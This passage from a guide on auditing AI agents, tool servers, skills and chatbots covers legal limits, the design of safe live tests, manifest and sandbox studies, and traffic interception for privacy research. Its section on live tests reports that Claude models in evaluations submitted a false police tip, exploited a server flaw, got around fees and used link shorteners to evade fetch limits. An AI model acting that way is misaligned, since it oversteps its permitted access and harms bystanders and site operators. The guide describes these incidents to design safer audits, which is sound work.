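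The appeals court's reasoning depended on how Comet works. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions. Only the user's browser contacts Amazon. The court concluded that the assistant is a tool and that the person using it is the one who "accesses" Amazon's computers.

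That protects the company that makes the agent more than the person who runs it, and in an audit that person is the auditor. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. In comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against users themselves. The judges did not rule on this, but they seemed wary of it, since one of their reasons for rejecting Amazon's theory was that it could expose users to criminal liability.

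Agents that use a browser in the cloud are a harder case, because the provider's servers contact the website directly. Ropes & Gray warn that this design could lead to a different result. Even if a court found that the provider had accessed the site, the auditor who gave the instruction might still be liable.

An explicit demand to stop also changes the auditor's legal position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company had no authorisation to keep accessing Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter, even though users had shared their passwords (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). The 2026 ruling distinguished that case without overturning it. An auditor who receives such a letter should stop all runs on that site and get legal advice before resuming.

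### European law and access to data

European Union law draws a clearer line between breach of contract and crime. A 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise intentional access "without right" when the person bypasses a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Its recitals add that breaking terms of service should not by itself be grounds for prosecution. Member states can be stricter. The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies even if no security measure was bypassed, and Parliament passed it without a defence for research. European data-protection law also applies to the auditor's recordings if they capture real people's details.

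Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms and search engines through a national regulator, if they need it to study systemic risks in the EU. They must be affiliated with a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. A separate provision of the article covers public data on these services and also extends to researchers at non-profit organisations. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data, including through terms that prohibited scraping.

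The right applies only to services that the Commission has designated, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It covers AI features inside those services, such as Grok on X, but covers a separate browser agent or tool server only if the Commission designates that product too. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025. At the start of 2026, the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it. The duties begin four months after a provider is notified of designation, so an auditor should check both the current list and the notification date.

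An auditor with access to a provider's internal data could settle questions that can't be settled from outside, such as whether the provider deletes old chats as promised. That access would not give the auditor permission to run an agent on somebody else's website.

### The proposed safe harbour

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed that AI companies make two commitments. The first is not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. The second is to protect their accounts from suspension, either by letting an independent body such as a university approve researchers in advance or by offering a fair appeal afterwards. The second commitment matters because a company can end a study by closing an account, without going to court.

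Companies object that attackers could call themselves researchers. During a test, an attempt to extract private data looks much the same whatever its purpose. The proposal partly addresses this by judging conduct afterwards and removing protection from anyone who harms users or keeps their data. That works better for lawsuits than for suspensions, which a company may need to impose within minutes. Advance approval would help, but it would favour researchers at well-known institutions.

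Privacy is another objection. The data behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal came from an academic's personality quiz on Facebook, and Facebook cited its privacy obligations when it disabled the New York University accounts. The US Federal Trade Commission, which had imposed those obligations, publicly replied that they did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research. Some advocates of research access would prefer legislation, because a company can withdraw a voluntary promise and decide for itself what good faith means.

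The proposal also leaves a gap for agent audits. A promise from Perplexity would protect Comet's auditors from Perplexity, but not from Amazon or other websites that Comet visits. That protection would require legislation or consent from each site.

### When a live test reaches bystanders

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On one page, part of a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a form saying it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

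An outside auditor could easily have designed the same test, since random pages and automatically generated tasks are a natural way to get a representative sample. A traditional web census can include a randomly chosen police page without harm because the crawler only loads it, but an agent may also act on what it finds there.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a token or fee to reach data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a page-fetching tool. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

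Tests that involve hacking can do more damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of 43 runs (21%) by the UK AI Security Institute led to actions that affected real people and organisations. The model was attempting a hacking challenge with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off, so this rate is a poor estimate of how often a shopping agent would cause harm.

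A pilot with no unwanted submissions is weak evidence that a larger study will be safe. After 50 such runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 6% (the upper 95% confidence limit), which would mean nearly 90 unwanted submissions in a study of 1,500 sessions.

### Rules for live tests

Any action with consequences is safest on a website that the auditor runs. On other sites, the limits should depend on what the agent might do.

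| Action | Auditor's own site | Someone else's site |
|---|---|---|
| Read public pages | Yes | Yes, within a request limit |
| Log in | Yes, with a test account | With a test account, after checking the terms |
| Type into a form without sending it | Yes | With invented data only |
| Send a form, message or booking | Yes | Only with the operator's written consent |
| Report something to police or emergency services | Simulation only | Never |

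Test accounts keep real people's messages and contacts out of the agent's reach. The data in them should be invented even if the agent never presses "submit". *Leaky Forms* (Senol, Acar and colleagues, 2022) found that scripts on 1,844 of the 100,000 popular sites crawled from the EU sent email addresses to trackers before the visitor submitted the form. An invented phone number may belong to someone, so the auditor should use a number they control or one reserved for fiction. Invented data can also mislead its recipient, as the false tip could have done, so sending it requires consent.

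Request limits should apply to each site across the whole study. With 30 agents and 5 runs, one booking task could reserve 150 tables at the same restaurant. Cancelling them later would not bring back customers the restaurant had already turned away. If each session also loaded 40 pages, the site would receive 6,000 page requests. That is about four a minute over a day, but 100 a minute over an hour, which could slow a small site.

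Telling an agent not to submit anything is not enough, because agents sometimes work around restrictions. If the agent uses a local browser, the auditor can route its traffic through a proxy that blocks submissions and permits only listed sites. The proxy has to check the final destination of every redirect, or a shortened link may get past it. Some sites also change records in response to an ordinary page request, so the auditor should test the block on each site first.

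The stop procedure should specify in advance what ends a run, such as a visit to an unlisted site, an attempted payment or a complaint. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated version for Anthropic's own tests. When a classifier detects an attempt to escape the test environment or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. An outside auditor cannot block a cloud agent's individual actions and may end the session too late. Cloud agents should therefore perform consequential tasks only on the auditor's own sites or on sites whose owners have consented.

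Ethics review should cover anyone who might read or act on what the agent sends. University boards can miss these people because their rules focus on human subjects, and a study of websites may appear to have none. In 2021, Princeton researchers used fictitious identities to email websites and ask how the sites handled privacy requests. The university's board had decided that this was not human-subjects research, but some recipients took the emails as legal threats, and the researchers stopped the study and apologised.

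The auditor should immediately tell anyone the test may have harmed, which requires a complete record of every address contacted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 test transcripts missed a set with internet access, which recorded a fourth break-in to a real system.

The auditor can wait until data collection ends to report the findings, since a provider that knows about an audit could change the agent's behaviour partway through. The auditor should then send the evidence to the provider and the other companies named, with a fixed publication date. Thirty days is usually enough to correct a mistake about who owns a domain. Security flaws need longer, and 90 days is a common limit. If a flaw remains unfixed, the auditor can publish the result without naming the site.

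### Whether a research crawler should identify itself

Many researchers who scan the Internet name their project in each request and link to a page with contact details and a way to opt out. A site operator who notices strange traffic can then find out what it is and stop it without legal help. There is a similar case for obeying robots.txt, because the operator pays for the traffic and may know of risks that the researcher cannot see, such as a page that triggers an expensive database search. Researchers who disguise their crawler also make it harder to claim good faith later.

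Those who favour an unmarked crawler argue that a site can behave well whenever a known researcher visits. The site may then treat a declared crawler differently from its users, and a crawler that declares an AI name can be blocked altogether. Letting sites opt out also lets those with something to hide leave the sample. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sites share visitors' data improperly. If 30% of those sites exclude crawlers but only 5% of the others do, the auditor finds the practice on 70 of the remaining 925 sites, or 7.6% instead of 10%. Supporters of unmarked crawlers can also cite the robots.txt standard, which states that its rules are not a form of access authorisation.

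Auditors have the strongest reason to identify themselves when they run bulk crawls, which place a large burden on sites and involve no user. When testing an agent, the auditor should leave its User-Agent string unchanged, because altering it would make the tested product different from the one people use. The auditor can still keep the number of visits low, publish a contact page with the network addresses used, and honour requests to stop.

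If a declared crawler and an unmarked one might get different results, the auditor can send both to a small random sample of sites whose robots.txt permits both. This measures the effect of declaring the crawler, but only on sites that allow crawling. The auditor should report how many sites exclude crawlers and calculate how far they could shift the result, as with skills that fail to download.

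## Examining tools, skills and connected apps

The easiest way to audit tools in bulk is to read what their developers publish. Most tools come with a manifest, a structured description that guides when the agent's model calls the tool and what it sends. An auditor can collect manifests, and often source code, without running the tool or contacting the service behind it. Tang and colleagues extracted 1,328,233 tool specifications from source code.

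### Reading a manifest

Suppose a company called TableFinder publishes a tool for booking restaurants. Formats differ, but its manifest might contain these fields:

| Field | Content | What the auditor can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Address | A server on TableFinder's domain | TableFinder receives every call |
| Name | book_table | The tool changes a record outside the chat |
| Description | "Books a table. Include a summary of the conversation so far." | The model will probably send more than a booking needs |
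| date, party_size | Required | Any booking needs these |
| phone | Required | TableFinder receives something that identifies the user |
| conversation_summary | Optional, free text | TableFinder could receive anything the user has typed |
| Read-only label | Yes | The label is wrong, since a booking changes a record |
| Privacy policy | A link | The auditor can compare this text with the parameters |

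Each parameter could carry data to whoever owns the address. The manifest does not show whether an agent will fill in the optional summary or whether TableFinder passes the phone number to anyone besides the restaurant.

If the source code is public, the auditor can also check whether a value that enters the tool ends up in a log, a file or a request to another domain. These results need to include the number of tools checked as well as the number that leak. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026), a study of privacy leaks in MCP servers, concludes that leaks occur more often in categories with many servers, such as developer tools. Those categories do have more servers with leaks, but not always a larger share. In the PulseMCP directory, 57 of 624 developer tools had a leak (9%), compared with 39 of 155 collaboration tools (25%).

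### GPT Actions in 2024

The most detailed study of manifests covers GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that users could build and share. Some GPTs had Actions, which sent data to an outside service. For *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2025) collected about 119,500 GPTs in May 2024, mostly through third-party indexes because OpenAI offered no complete list. Only 4.6% of them had an Action, and many shared the same ones, which left 4,592 distinct Actions.

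Developers described the data these Actions collect in 40,261 free-text entries. One might write "city, state" and another the French for "name of the municipality". Three reviewers labelled 1,000 of the descriptions, starting from Android's list of data types. OpenAI's GPT-4o then classified the rest, guided each time by the five most similar labelled examples. At first 35% of descriptions fitted no category, so the researchers added categories until 145 data types covered 92% of the descriptions. In a check of 2,013 further descriptions, the model chose the right data type about 92% of the time. It struggled most with empty descriptions and those that covered several kinds of data.

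Half of the Actions collected at least five data types. Among GPTs with Actions, 9.1% had one that collected security credentials, which OpenAI prohibited. Most of these Actions asked for API keys, the codes that let one program use another. Only 0.7% of GPTs with Actions had one that asked for a password. Since few GPTs had Actions, the 9.1% amounts to about 500 GPTs, or 0.4% of the whole collection.

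Wu and colleagues classed 83% of Actions as third-party by comparing domain names. Some appeared in many GPTs. AdIntelli, an advertising service, was in roughly 190 GPTs, or 3.5% of those with Actions. It received each GPT's name and purpose, along with keywords from the conversation. If it could recognise a user, this data could let it follow them from one GPT to another.

Actions in the same GPT also shared the conversation. When the researchers tried a recipe GPT, the recipe Action received only ingredients and dietary preferences, while an advertising Action received the user's entire query, including health details.

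The researchers also used a language model to compare each Action's data types with its privacy policy. Nearly half of the Actions had policies that covered more than half of their data types, but only 5.8% had policies that covered all of them, even in vague terms.

The 5.8% is probably too low. In a manual check of 625 items, the method found undisclosed data with about 87% precision, 99% recall and 87% accuracy. If all three figures describe the same items, the method wrongly reported as undisclosed about 73 of the 151 data types that the policies disclosed. At that rate, and if errors were independent, an Action that properly disclosed five data types would pass on all five only about 4% of the time. A third of the errors involved user queries, so they were not fully independent, but a measure that requires every item to pass is still very sensitive to false alarms.

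Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service*, found that 91 (18%) of the 500 GPTs with the most conversations used at least one outside service, about four times the share that Wu and colleagues found among all GPTs. Yan and Yu's team took the details from OpenAI's pages because third-party indexes can be out of date. For one PDF tool, an index listed only two of the three domains that received data.

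### The ChatGPT Apps directory

OpenAI has since opened a directory of ChatGPT Apps, which can display their own buttons and forms inside a chat. For *Confused ChatGPT*, Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) crawled the directory on 4 May 2026 and found 888 apps, up from 122 in December 2025. OpenAI had made 32 of them.

Each developer hosts its app as an MCP server, so an auditor can read the app's tools much as they would read TableFinder's. But the auditor cannot tell from the manifest which conversations the app will be used in. Once a user has connected an app, the model can call it in any later chat, even if the user does not mention the app. Apps in the same chat share that chat's context, as Actions did.

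Wang and colleagues also analysed the interface code of 806 apps. Some apps send the model follow-up messages composed while the app is running, often from text supplied by the developer's server. Reading the code beforehand cannot show what those messages will contain.

An auditor should not apply the 2024 percentages to this directory, because OpenAI reviews apps before listing them. Its policy at the time of the earlier study was that it might not review GPTs.

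### Running skills in a sandbox

An auditor can run a skill in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records its behaviour, to see what the skill does as well as what it could do. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, used a sandbox to look for skills that expose passwords and keys. They randomly sampled a tenth of the SkillsMP marketplace but ran only the skills that already looked suspicious.

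| Stage | Skills |
|---|---|
| Listed on SkillsMP on 12 February 2026 | 170,226 |
| Drawn at random | 17,022 |
| Contained a keyword related to credentials | 8,679 |
| Passed closer checks of text and code, so the team ran them | 3,156 |
| Showed a suspicious sign while running | 1,427 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 520 |

The sandbox recorded network traffic, file changes, system calls and printed output. The researchers planted canary values, which were fake credentials with a marker unique to each skill. They ran each skill three times on an ordinary task and three times on material containing hostile instructions. A skill went to the reviewers if it showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or one hostile run.

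The reviewers cleared 907 of the 1,427 skills, because those skills had sent a credential to a service that needed it and had disclosed this. Without that review, nearly two-thirds of the reported cases would have been wrong. Of the 520 confirmed cases, the reviewers judged 437 careless and 83 malicious.

Printed output was the most common route, found in 394 skills. Programmers often print a value to check that their code works, and normally it stays on their screen. But agent software passes printed output to the language model, so the same line of code can send the value to the company that runs the model.

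The 520 skills are 3.1% of the sample, but that is a lower bound because the team never ran 13,866 of the sampled skills. If 1% of those also leaked credentials, the total would rise to about 659, or 3.9%. The team could have checked this with little effort by running a random 300 of the excluded skills. If none leaked, the share among all the excluded skills would probably be below 1%.

Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, avoided this problem by running almost every skill they sampled. They took 6,309 skill listings from the middle of the popularity range on two marketplaces. A language model read each skill's files to infer what it could do, and an agent then ran all but three of the skills in a sandbox, mostly once each.

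| Behaviour | Inferred from the files | Recorded in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Running shell (command-line) commands | About 50% | 8.2% |
| Writing files | 31% | 40.8% |
| Contacting outside addresses | 31% | 4.5% |
| Reading credentials | 13% | 5.5% |

Most of the recorded shares are lower because one session uses only part of a skill. For example, some skills included a setup script that changes the agent's configuration, but the agent never ran it because nothing in the skill's files referred to it. The sandbox also had no open internet access, which may have stopped some skills early.

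The higher figure for writing files has a different problem, because agents also write files on their own initiative. In a smaller group of tests, Pandey and colleagues also ran the agent without the skill, and it used shell commands every time, so even the 8.2% may reflect the agent more than the skills. An auditor should run the same task several times with and without the skill and report the difference.

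Reading the skills also flagged different ones from running them. At least one method flagged 3,339 listings, but both flagged only 978 of them (29%). Three of the five researchers work for Metano Labs, which makes the scanner, and nobody outside the company has evaluated the scanner.

Skill authors' declarations were little help. A skill can list tools that the agent may use without asking the user, but the list does not block other tools. Only 770 of the 6,061 listings with readable settings included such a list, and 457 of those lists left out something the skill could do.

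### Probing live tool servers

Remote tool servers often have no public code, and a deployed server can differ from its published version. Scans in July 2026 confirmed 640 servers, and Padilla tested 414 of them by sending requests. The rest refused the tests, gave unusable responses or had gone offline.

Of the 414 servers, 380 (92%) did not use OAuth, a standard way for users to grant limited access to an account. Some of these required a fixed token or key instead, though Padilla sometimes calls the whole group unauthenticated. Only one scan counted the servers that let anyone call a tool without a credential, and it found 106 of 464 (23%). Padilla excluded servers that demanded a login before responding, so neither percentage describes remote servers in general.

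Some of the results depended on how the operator had set up the server, which a reviewer cannot see in the source code. Padilla inferred that one server could reach an internal address at its cloud host because a response took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3. The tests also requested each server's list of tools twice in a session to see whether it changed. Other findings did not require a live test. Padilla counted 687 tools that could run shell commands, judging by their names and descriptions. A reviewer could also have found one of the three flaws described in detail, an unsafe database query, by reading the source code.

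An audit of data flows can use much gentler requests. For *Ads for Agents*, researchers looked for paid advertisements in tool results in November 2026. Of the 1,179,788 tools on open servers, they considered 463,551 safe to call because the tools appeared to be read-only, accepted invented inputs, and avoided private data and charges to advertisers. They called 355,460 of these with harmless queries, and 214,186 returned a usable result. These rules still carry some risk, since a third of the tools they considered safe had no read-only label and qualified only because their names contained a word such as "get" or "list".

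The live calls found evidence of advertising in the results from 226 servers, including 84 whose descriptions contained none. The descriptions of 495 servers contained such evidence, but only 142 of those servers also returned advertisements in response to these queries. Calling the servers without reading their descriptions would therefore have missed the other 353.

### How often detectors are wrong

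At this scale, auditors have to rely on software for most judgements, and they rarely know its error rate. Padilla checked the 68 reported flaws by hand but did not measure how often the individual tests gave false alarms or missed real flaws.

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, measured this for three scanners used on ClawHub, which grew from 33,399 skills to 65,175 in 91 days. Users had left neither a star nor a comment on 78% of listings. All three scanners gave a definite result for 61,990 skills but disagreed about 23,702 of them (38%). At least one scanner flagged 24,148, and all three flagged only 446. An auditor could therefore report a problem in 39% of these skills or in 0.7%, depending on how many scanners had to agree.

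To find out which scanner was right, two reviewers independently labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and then settled their disagreements. They flagged a skill if it had a definite concern that a person should look into, even if the skill wasn't malicious.

| Scanner | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 67.40% | 18.72% |
| Static analysis (fixed rules applied to the files) | 21.67% | 74.84% | 4.62% |
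| VirusTotal (combined results of many security engines) | 25.11% | 50.74% | 15.46% |

The best scanner missed about four in ten of the skills that the reviewers flagged, and the other two missed at least three-quarters. The reviewers would also have flagged about 24% of the skills that all three scanners cleared.

These rates are weighted to represent a pool of 276 skills, not the whole marketplace. The pool was small because Xiong and Zhang needed skills whose current files exactly matched an archived copy, and the public archive became inaccessible during the study. Skills that had not changed since March may be easier or harder to judge than the rest. An auditor who wants to correct a published percentage for scanner error should have people label a random sample from the same list the percentage describes.

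### What these methods miss

Counting parameters overstates some data flows and misses others. If 1,000 tools have a field for a phone number but agents fill it in for only 300, a count based on manifests is more than three times the true number. Agents can also send a phone number in a free-text search field, which the count would miss. Nearly half of the GPTs with Actions in the 2024 study sent search queries to an outside service. Reading a tool's code does not correct these errors, because the agent's model generates the contents of each field.

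None of these methods can follow data after it reaches a remote server. *Ads for Agents* attributed the advertisements in 49 software packages to the packages' operators. In 22 of these, the paid links came from the operator's server and the package only passed them on, so the attribution had to rely mostly on the operators' own statements. A server can likewise forward a phone number to another company without any sign in the package or the response. A canary value exposes this only if someone later uses the planted number.

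A tool's response can also depend on the caller and the query. *Ads for Agents* found that repeating a query returned almost the same set of advertisements, with an average overlap of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the topic lowered the overlap by 0.42. All of the study's calls came from one location and used no account, so it does not show what logged-in users receive. Another 159,724 endpoints required credentials. An auditor can vary the account, location and query, but testing 1,000 tools with two accounts, two locations and four queries takes 16,000 calls, before any repeats.

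## Recording traffic on a device the auditor controls

Manifests and source code show what data a tool could send. To see what an agent sends during a real task, the auditor can run it on their own computer and record the network traffic. Nearly all of that traffic is encrypted, so the auditor first needs a way to read it.

### How an intercepting proxy works

When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate, a digital document that ties an encryption key to the site's name. The browser accepts the certificate only if it carries the signature of an authority on the browser's list of trusted authorities. An intercepting proxy is a program that uses this list to place itself between the browser and the site:

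1. The auditor creates a certificate authority, adds it to the browser's trusted list and routes the browser's traffic through the proxy.
2. When the browser asks for a restaurant's site, the proxy opens its own encrypted connection to that site.
3. The proxy creates a certificate in the site's name, signs it with the auditor's authority and presents it to the browser.
4. The browser finds the authority on its list and sends its request, encrypted with keys that it shares with the proxy.
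5. The proxy decrypts the request, saves a copy, encrypts it again and sends it on. The response comes back the same way.

The saved copy contains the full address, headers, cookies and body of each request. The auditor must control the device, because a stranger on the same network cannot add a certificate authority to the browser's trusted list.

Certificate pinning prevents auditors from intercepting an app's encrypted traffic. A pinned app accepts only the certificate or key stored in it, so it rejects the auditor's and the connection fails. The auditor learns only that the app tried to connect. Auditors can sometimes remove the check by altering the app, but they are then testing a modified product.

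Some programs also bypass the proxy. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that desktop programs such as Claude Desktop could do this through QUIC, a newer way of carrying web traffic. For *ShieldNet*, their system for detecting malicious tool servers, they blocked QUIC during recording so that the programs fell back to connections the proxy could read. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a system for controlling coding agents, blocks every outbound connection that does not go through its proxy. This prevents silent bypasses, but a program that refuses to use the proxy may stop working.

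### Recording in the browser and the operating system

| Where the auditor records | What it adds | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepting proxy | Contents of requests from any program that accepts the proxy | Certificate pinning, or programs that bypass the proxy |
| Browser | The script that sent each request, and what it read from the page | Traffic from programs outside the browser |
| Operating system | The program that opened each connection, including programs outside the browser | Encrypted contents |

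None of the three can record a step that takes place on someone else's server.

Browser recording can show why a request happened. For *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) tested 42 chatbots, partly with VisibleV8, a version of Chromium that logs what each script does. They traced how trackers obtained the titles that chatbots generate for conversations. Google Analytics read the page's title property, while Meta's tracking script searched the page for the title element. Microsoft Clarity, which records sessions so that site owners can replay them, read the text on the page. On two chatbots, Clarity captured the prompt from the input box before the conversation had a title.

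Operating-system recording covers more programs but reveals less about each request. As *AgentBouncer* explains, installing a software package and sending stolen data to an attacker both appear as a connection to a numerical address on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. A packet capture, which saves the raw traffic, often also shows the domain name the program looked up. It still doesn't show the contents, so Yuan and colleagues combined packet captures with proxy records in chronological order.

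An agent installed on the auditor's computer may do part of its work elsewhere. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded the coding agent Claude Code and found that it delegated web searches to the model's servers. The device therefore showed traffic to and from those servers but no connection to a search engine. The agent fetched specific pages from the device itself, so those connections were visible. An auditor who saw only the page fetches would undercount the services involved in the task.

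### From a request to a finding

A recording of one chatbot session can contain hundreds of requests, most of them for images, scripts and fonts. Suppose the auditor installs an invented browser extension called TableMate and asks it to book a table for two near Quillon Yard. The auditor has given it a canary email address and a canary phone number, 2025550142. Among the recorded requests is this one:

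| Part of the request | Content |
|---|---|
| Address | `events.brightmetric.example/collect` |
| Origin header | TableMate's extension identifier |
| `title` | `Table%20for%20two%20near%20Quillon%20Yard` |
| `p` | `MjAyNTU1MDE0Mg==` |
| `uid` | 64 hexadecimal characters |

To find the **receiving domain**, the auditor reduces the address to the part that an organisation registers, here `brightmetric.example`. This groups `events.brightmetric.example` with any other subdomain of `brightmetric.example`. Software does this with a public list of suffixes such as `co.uk`, because some registered names have more than two parts, as in `shop.co.uk`.

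**The auditor maps the domain to its owner.** Company records show that BrightMetric belongs to Northlight, which has no connection with TableMate's developer or the restaurant, so Northlight is a third party.

Owner lookups are fairly reliable for well-known trackers. Bekos and colleagues compared their own attributions with two public lists, from Disconnect and DuckDuckGo. Of the attributions, 88.9% matched both lists, 97.2% matched at least one, and none conflicted with either. Only one domain was unconfirmed, which implies that the check covered about 36 attributions. The study found 153 tracker domains on general-purpose chatbots alone, many more than the check covered, and attributions for the less familiar ones may be wrong more often.

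**The auditor classifies the request's purpose.** BrightMetric sells website statistics, so the label is "analytics". The domain alone may not be enough to determine the purpose. On google.com, for example, Jazlan and colleagues classed one path as advertising and Google Maps as "other". The label describes the service that received the data, and the company may also use the data for something else.

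**The auditor searches for the canary values.** The title is readable once the auditor replaces each `%20` with a space. The value of `p` is the phone number in base64, a common way of writing data as plain characters. The value of `uid` matches the SHA-256 hash of the canary email address. Unlike base64, a hash cannot be decoded, so the auditor hashes every canary value beforehand and searches the traffic for the results.

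Searching undecoded traffic for encoded canary values would miss many cases. If TableMate had added the country code and sent +12025550142, the base64 text would have been `KzEyMDI1NTUwMTQy`, which does not contain the encoded form of the shorter number. Jazlan and colleagues therefore decompressed and decoded the traffic before searching it. They also computed up to 11 kinds of hash for each value as written, in lower case and in capitals, for a total of up to 33 hashes per value. None of these would match if the sender had added a secret string to the value before hashing it.

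Differences in decoding may explain a conflict between two studies. Jazlan and colleagues found that Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent the exact prompt to Clarity. Bekos and colleagues tested the same three chatbots in May 2026 and found that Genspark and ChatOn sent trackers only titles, while SeaArt sent them neither titles nor prompts. Bekos and colleagues describe searching for prompts in plain and URL-encoded form, which would miss compressed text. The chatbots may also have changed between the studies, or responded differently to different prompts.

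The auditor can now report that, in this run, TableMate sent the phone number, the conversation title and a hash of the email address to BrightMetric, an analytics company owned by Northlight. Hashing does not make the email address anonymous in practice, because any company that holds the same address can compute the same hash and match the two records.

The origin header is evidence that TableMate, rather than the restaurant's page, sent the request. But an extension's scripts can also run inside the page, and requests they send from there may carry the website's origin instead. The auditor should therefore repeat the booking by hand with the extension removed. If the request still appears, the restaurant's site is the more likely source.

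### Ten browser assistants

Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, used this method on the ten most-installed Chrome extensions that could add answers to search results, chat about a page and summarise it. These ranged from Sider, with 4 million installations, to Copilot: AI Assistant, with 30,000.

They ran Chrome on a dedicated laptop and added the certificate of mitmproxy, a free intercepting proxy, to the browser's trusted list. Each experiment started with a new browser profile and, where possible, a new account. They visited 20 websites with each extension, half public and half behind a login, such as a university health portal. On each site they asked the extension for a summary and then asked a follow-up question. They logged in to the private sites with their own accounts, so the extensions handled real records. An outsider cannot easily create a realistic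 patient file on a hospital's system, though using invented records would have been less risky.

Nine of the ten extensions sent questions to their developers' servers to generate answers. The tenth, ChatGPT for Google, sent them straight to ChatGPT. None appeared to monitor ordinary scrolling and clicking, but many sent page content once the user asked for help. Harpa collected the full page on all 20 sites. Merlin also collected what the user had typed into forms, including a social security number on a US tax website. Perplexity's extension sent only the page's address, and Perplexity's server then fetched the page. The server had no access to the user's login, so it could not read private pages.

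Less data went to third parties, though some of it was sensitive. Merlin sent the user's exact question to Google Analytics. Sider, Merlin and TinaMind sent identifiers for the user or the chat to Google's analytics services, and Harpa and MaxAI sent page addresses to the analytics company Mixpanel.

Vekaria and colleagues tested for profiling through the assistants' answers, because a proxy cannot show whether a developer builds a profile from the data it receives. They invented a user, a rich man from southern California who was born in the 1980s and liked equestrian sports. They revealed these five facts by searching, by visiting relevant pages, or by having the assistant summarise those pages. Then they asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user was rich, and requested three holiday activities. They counted the answer to that request as personalised if at least one activity involved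 horses. In a control test, they asked the same questions without revealing anything first. They ran each test three times and took the majority result.

After the searches, ChatGPT for Google, Copilot, Monica and Sider correctly answered the questions about all five facts. They also personalised their suggestions, in the same tab and in a new one. However, when a search did not trigger an assistant automatically, the researchers typed the revealing text into its chat. Some assistants may therefore only have remembered what the user told them, which weakens the evidence of hidden profiling.

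The control test further weakens the evidence that Monica and Sider profile users. In that test, both answered that the user was born in the 1980s and liked equestrian sports, although they had not been given this information. The questions may have suggested these answers. Both assistants' results were the same after visits to the revealing pages, so those visits give no evidence of profiling.

The test also doesn't show whether a profile lasts from one session to the next, because the new tab belonged to the same session. To find out, an auditor could reveal the facts, close the browser, and ask the questions a day later from a new browser profile logged in to the same account. A second account that never received the facts would be the control. Harpa and Copilot stored the whole chat history in the browser and sent it with every new question, so using a new browser profile would also help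 distinguish memory on the device from memory on the server.

### Twenty chatbots

Jazlan and colleagues recorded one normal session on each of 20 chatbots. They found 47 third-party owners and 178 pairs, where a pair is one chatbot contacting one third-party domain. Counting pairs gives more weight to chatbots that use many trackers and to companies with several domains. Advertising domains accounted for 73 of the pairs but appeared on only 12 chatbots, while analytics domains appeared on 17. One chatbot, SeaArt, contacted 13 advertising companies.

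Much of the exposure came from ordinary tracking tools. A tracker on a news site usually records the page's title and address, but on a chatbot the title may summarise a private question. Kimi, Claude, Manus, Gemini and Genspark put the prompt or a word from it, such as "pregnancy", in the page title. Kimi's title reached Google's advertising service DoubleClick, and the titles from Claude and Manus reached Intercom, which supplies customer-support chat windows.

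Fifteen of the 20 chatbots sent a conversation's address or identifier to at least one third party. If the user has made the chat public, anyone can use the address to read it. If the chat is private, opening the address may require the user's login, but a tracker can still use the address to link several events to the same chat.

Testing each chatbot with one prompt probably missed some of these flows. Bekos and colleagues submitted two prompts and moved between the conversations. Of the 42 chatbots, 21 sent conversation titles to trackers and nine sent exact prompts. In closer tests of nine of the chatbots, six exposed the title or prompt as soon as the user submitted a question, and the other three did so only when the user returned to an earlier conversation. An audit of an agent should therefore include what users do after a task, such as reopening the conversation to check a booking.

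Among the 13 general-purpose chatbots that exposed titles or prompts, Bekos and colleagues found eight where one company received both the conversation data and the user's email address. Listing each data flow separately would hide that this company could connect the conversation to a person.

In the private modes that seven chatbots offered, Jazlan and colleagues found only 13 pairs, and no third party received conversation content or the user's identity. The drop from 178 to 13 exaggerates the effect of private mode, partly because the larger number covers all 20 chatbots. The researchers also started recording normal sessions when the page began to load, but private sessions only after they had switched private mode on, so trackers that ran while the page loaded would appear only in the normal recording.

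### What encrypted traffic reveals

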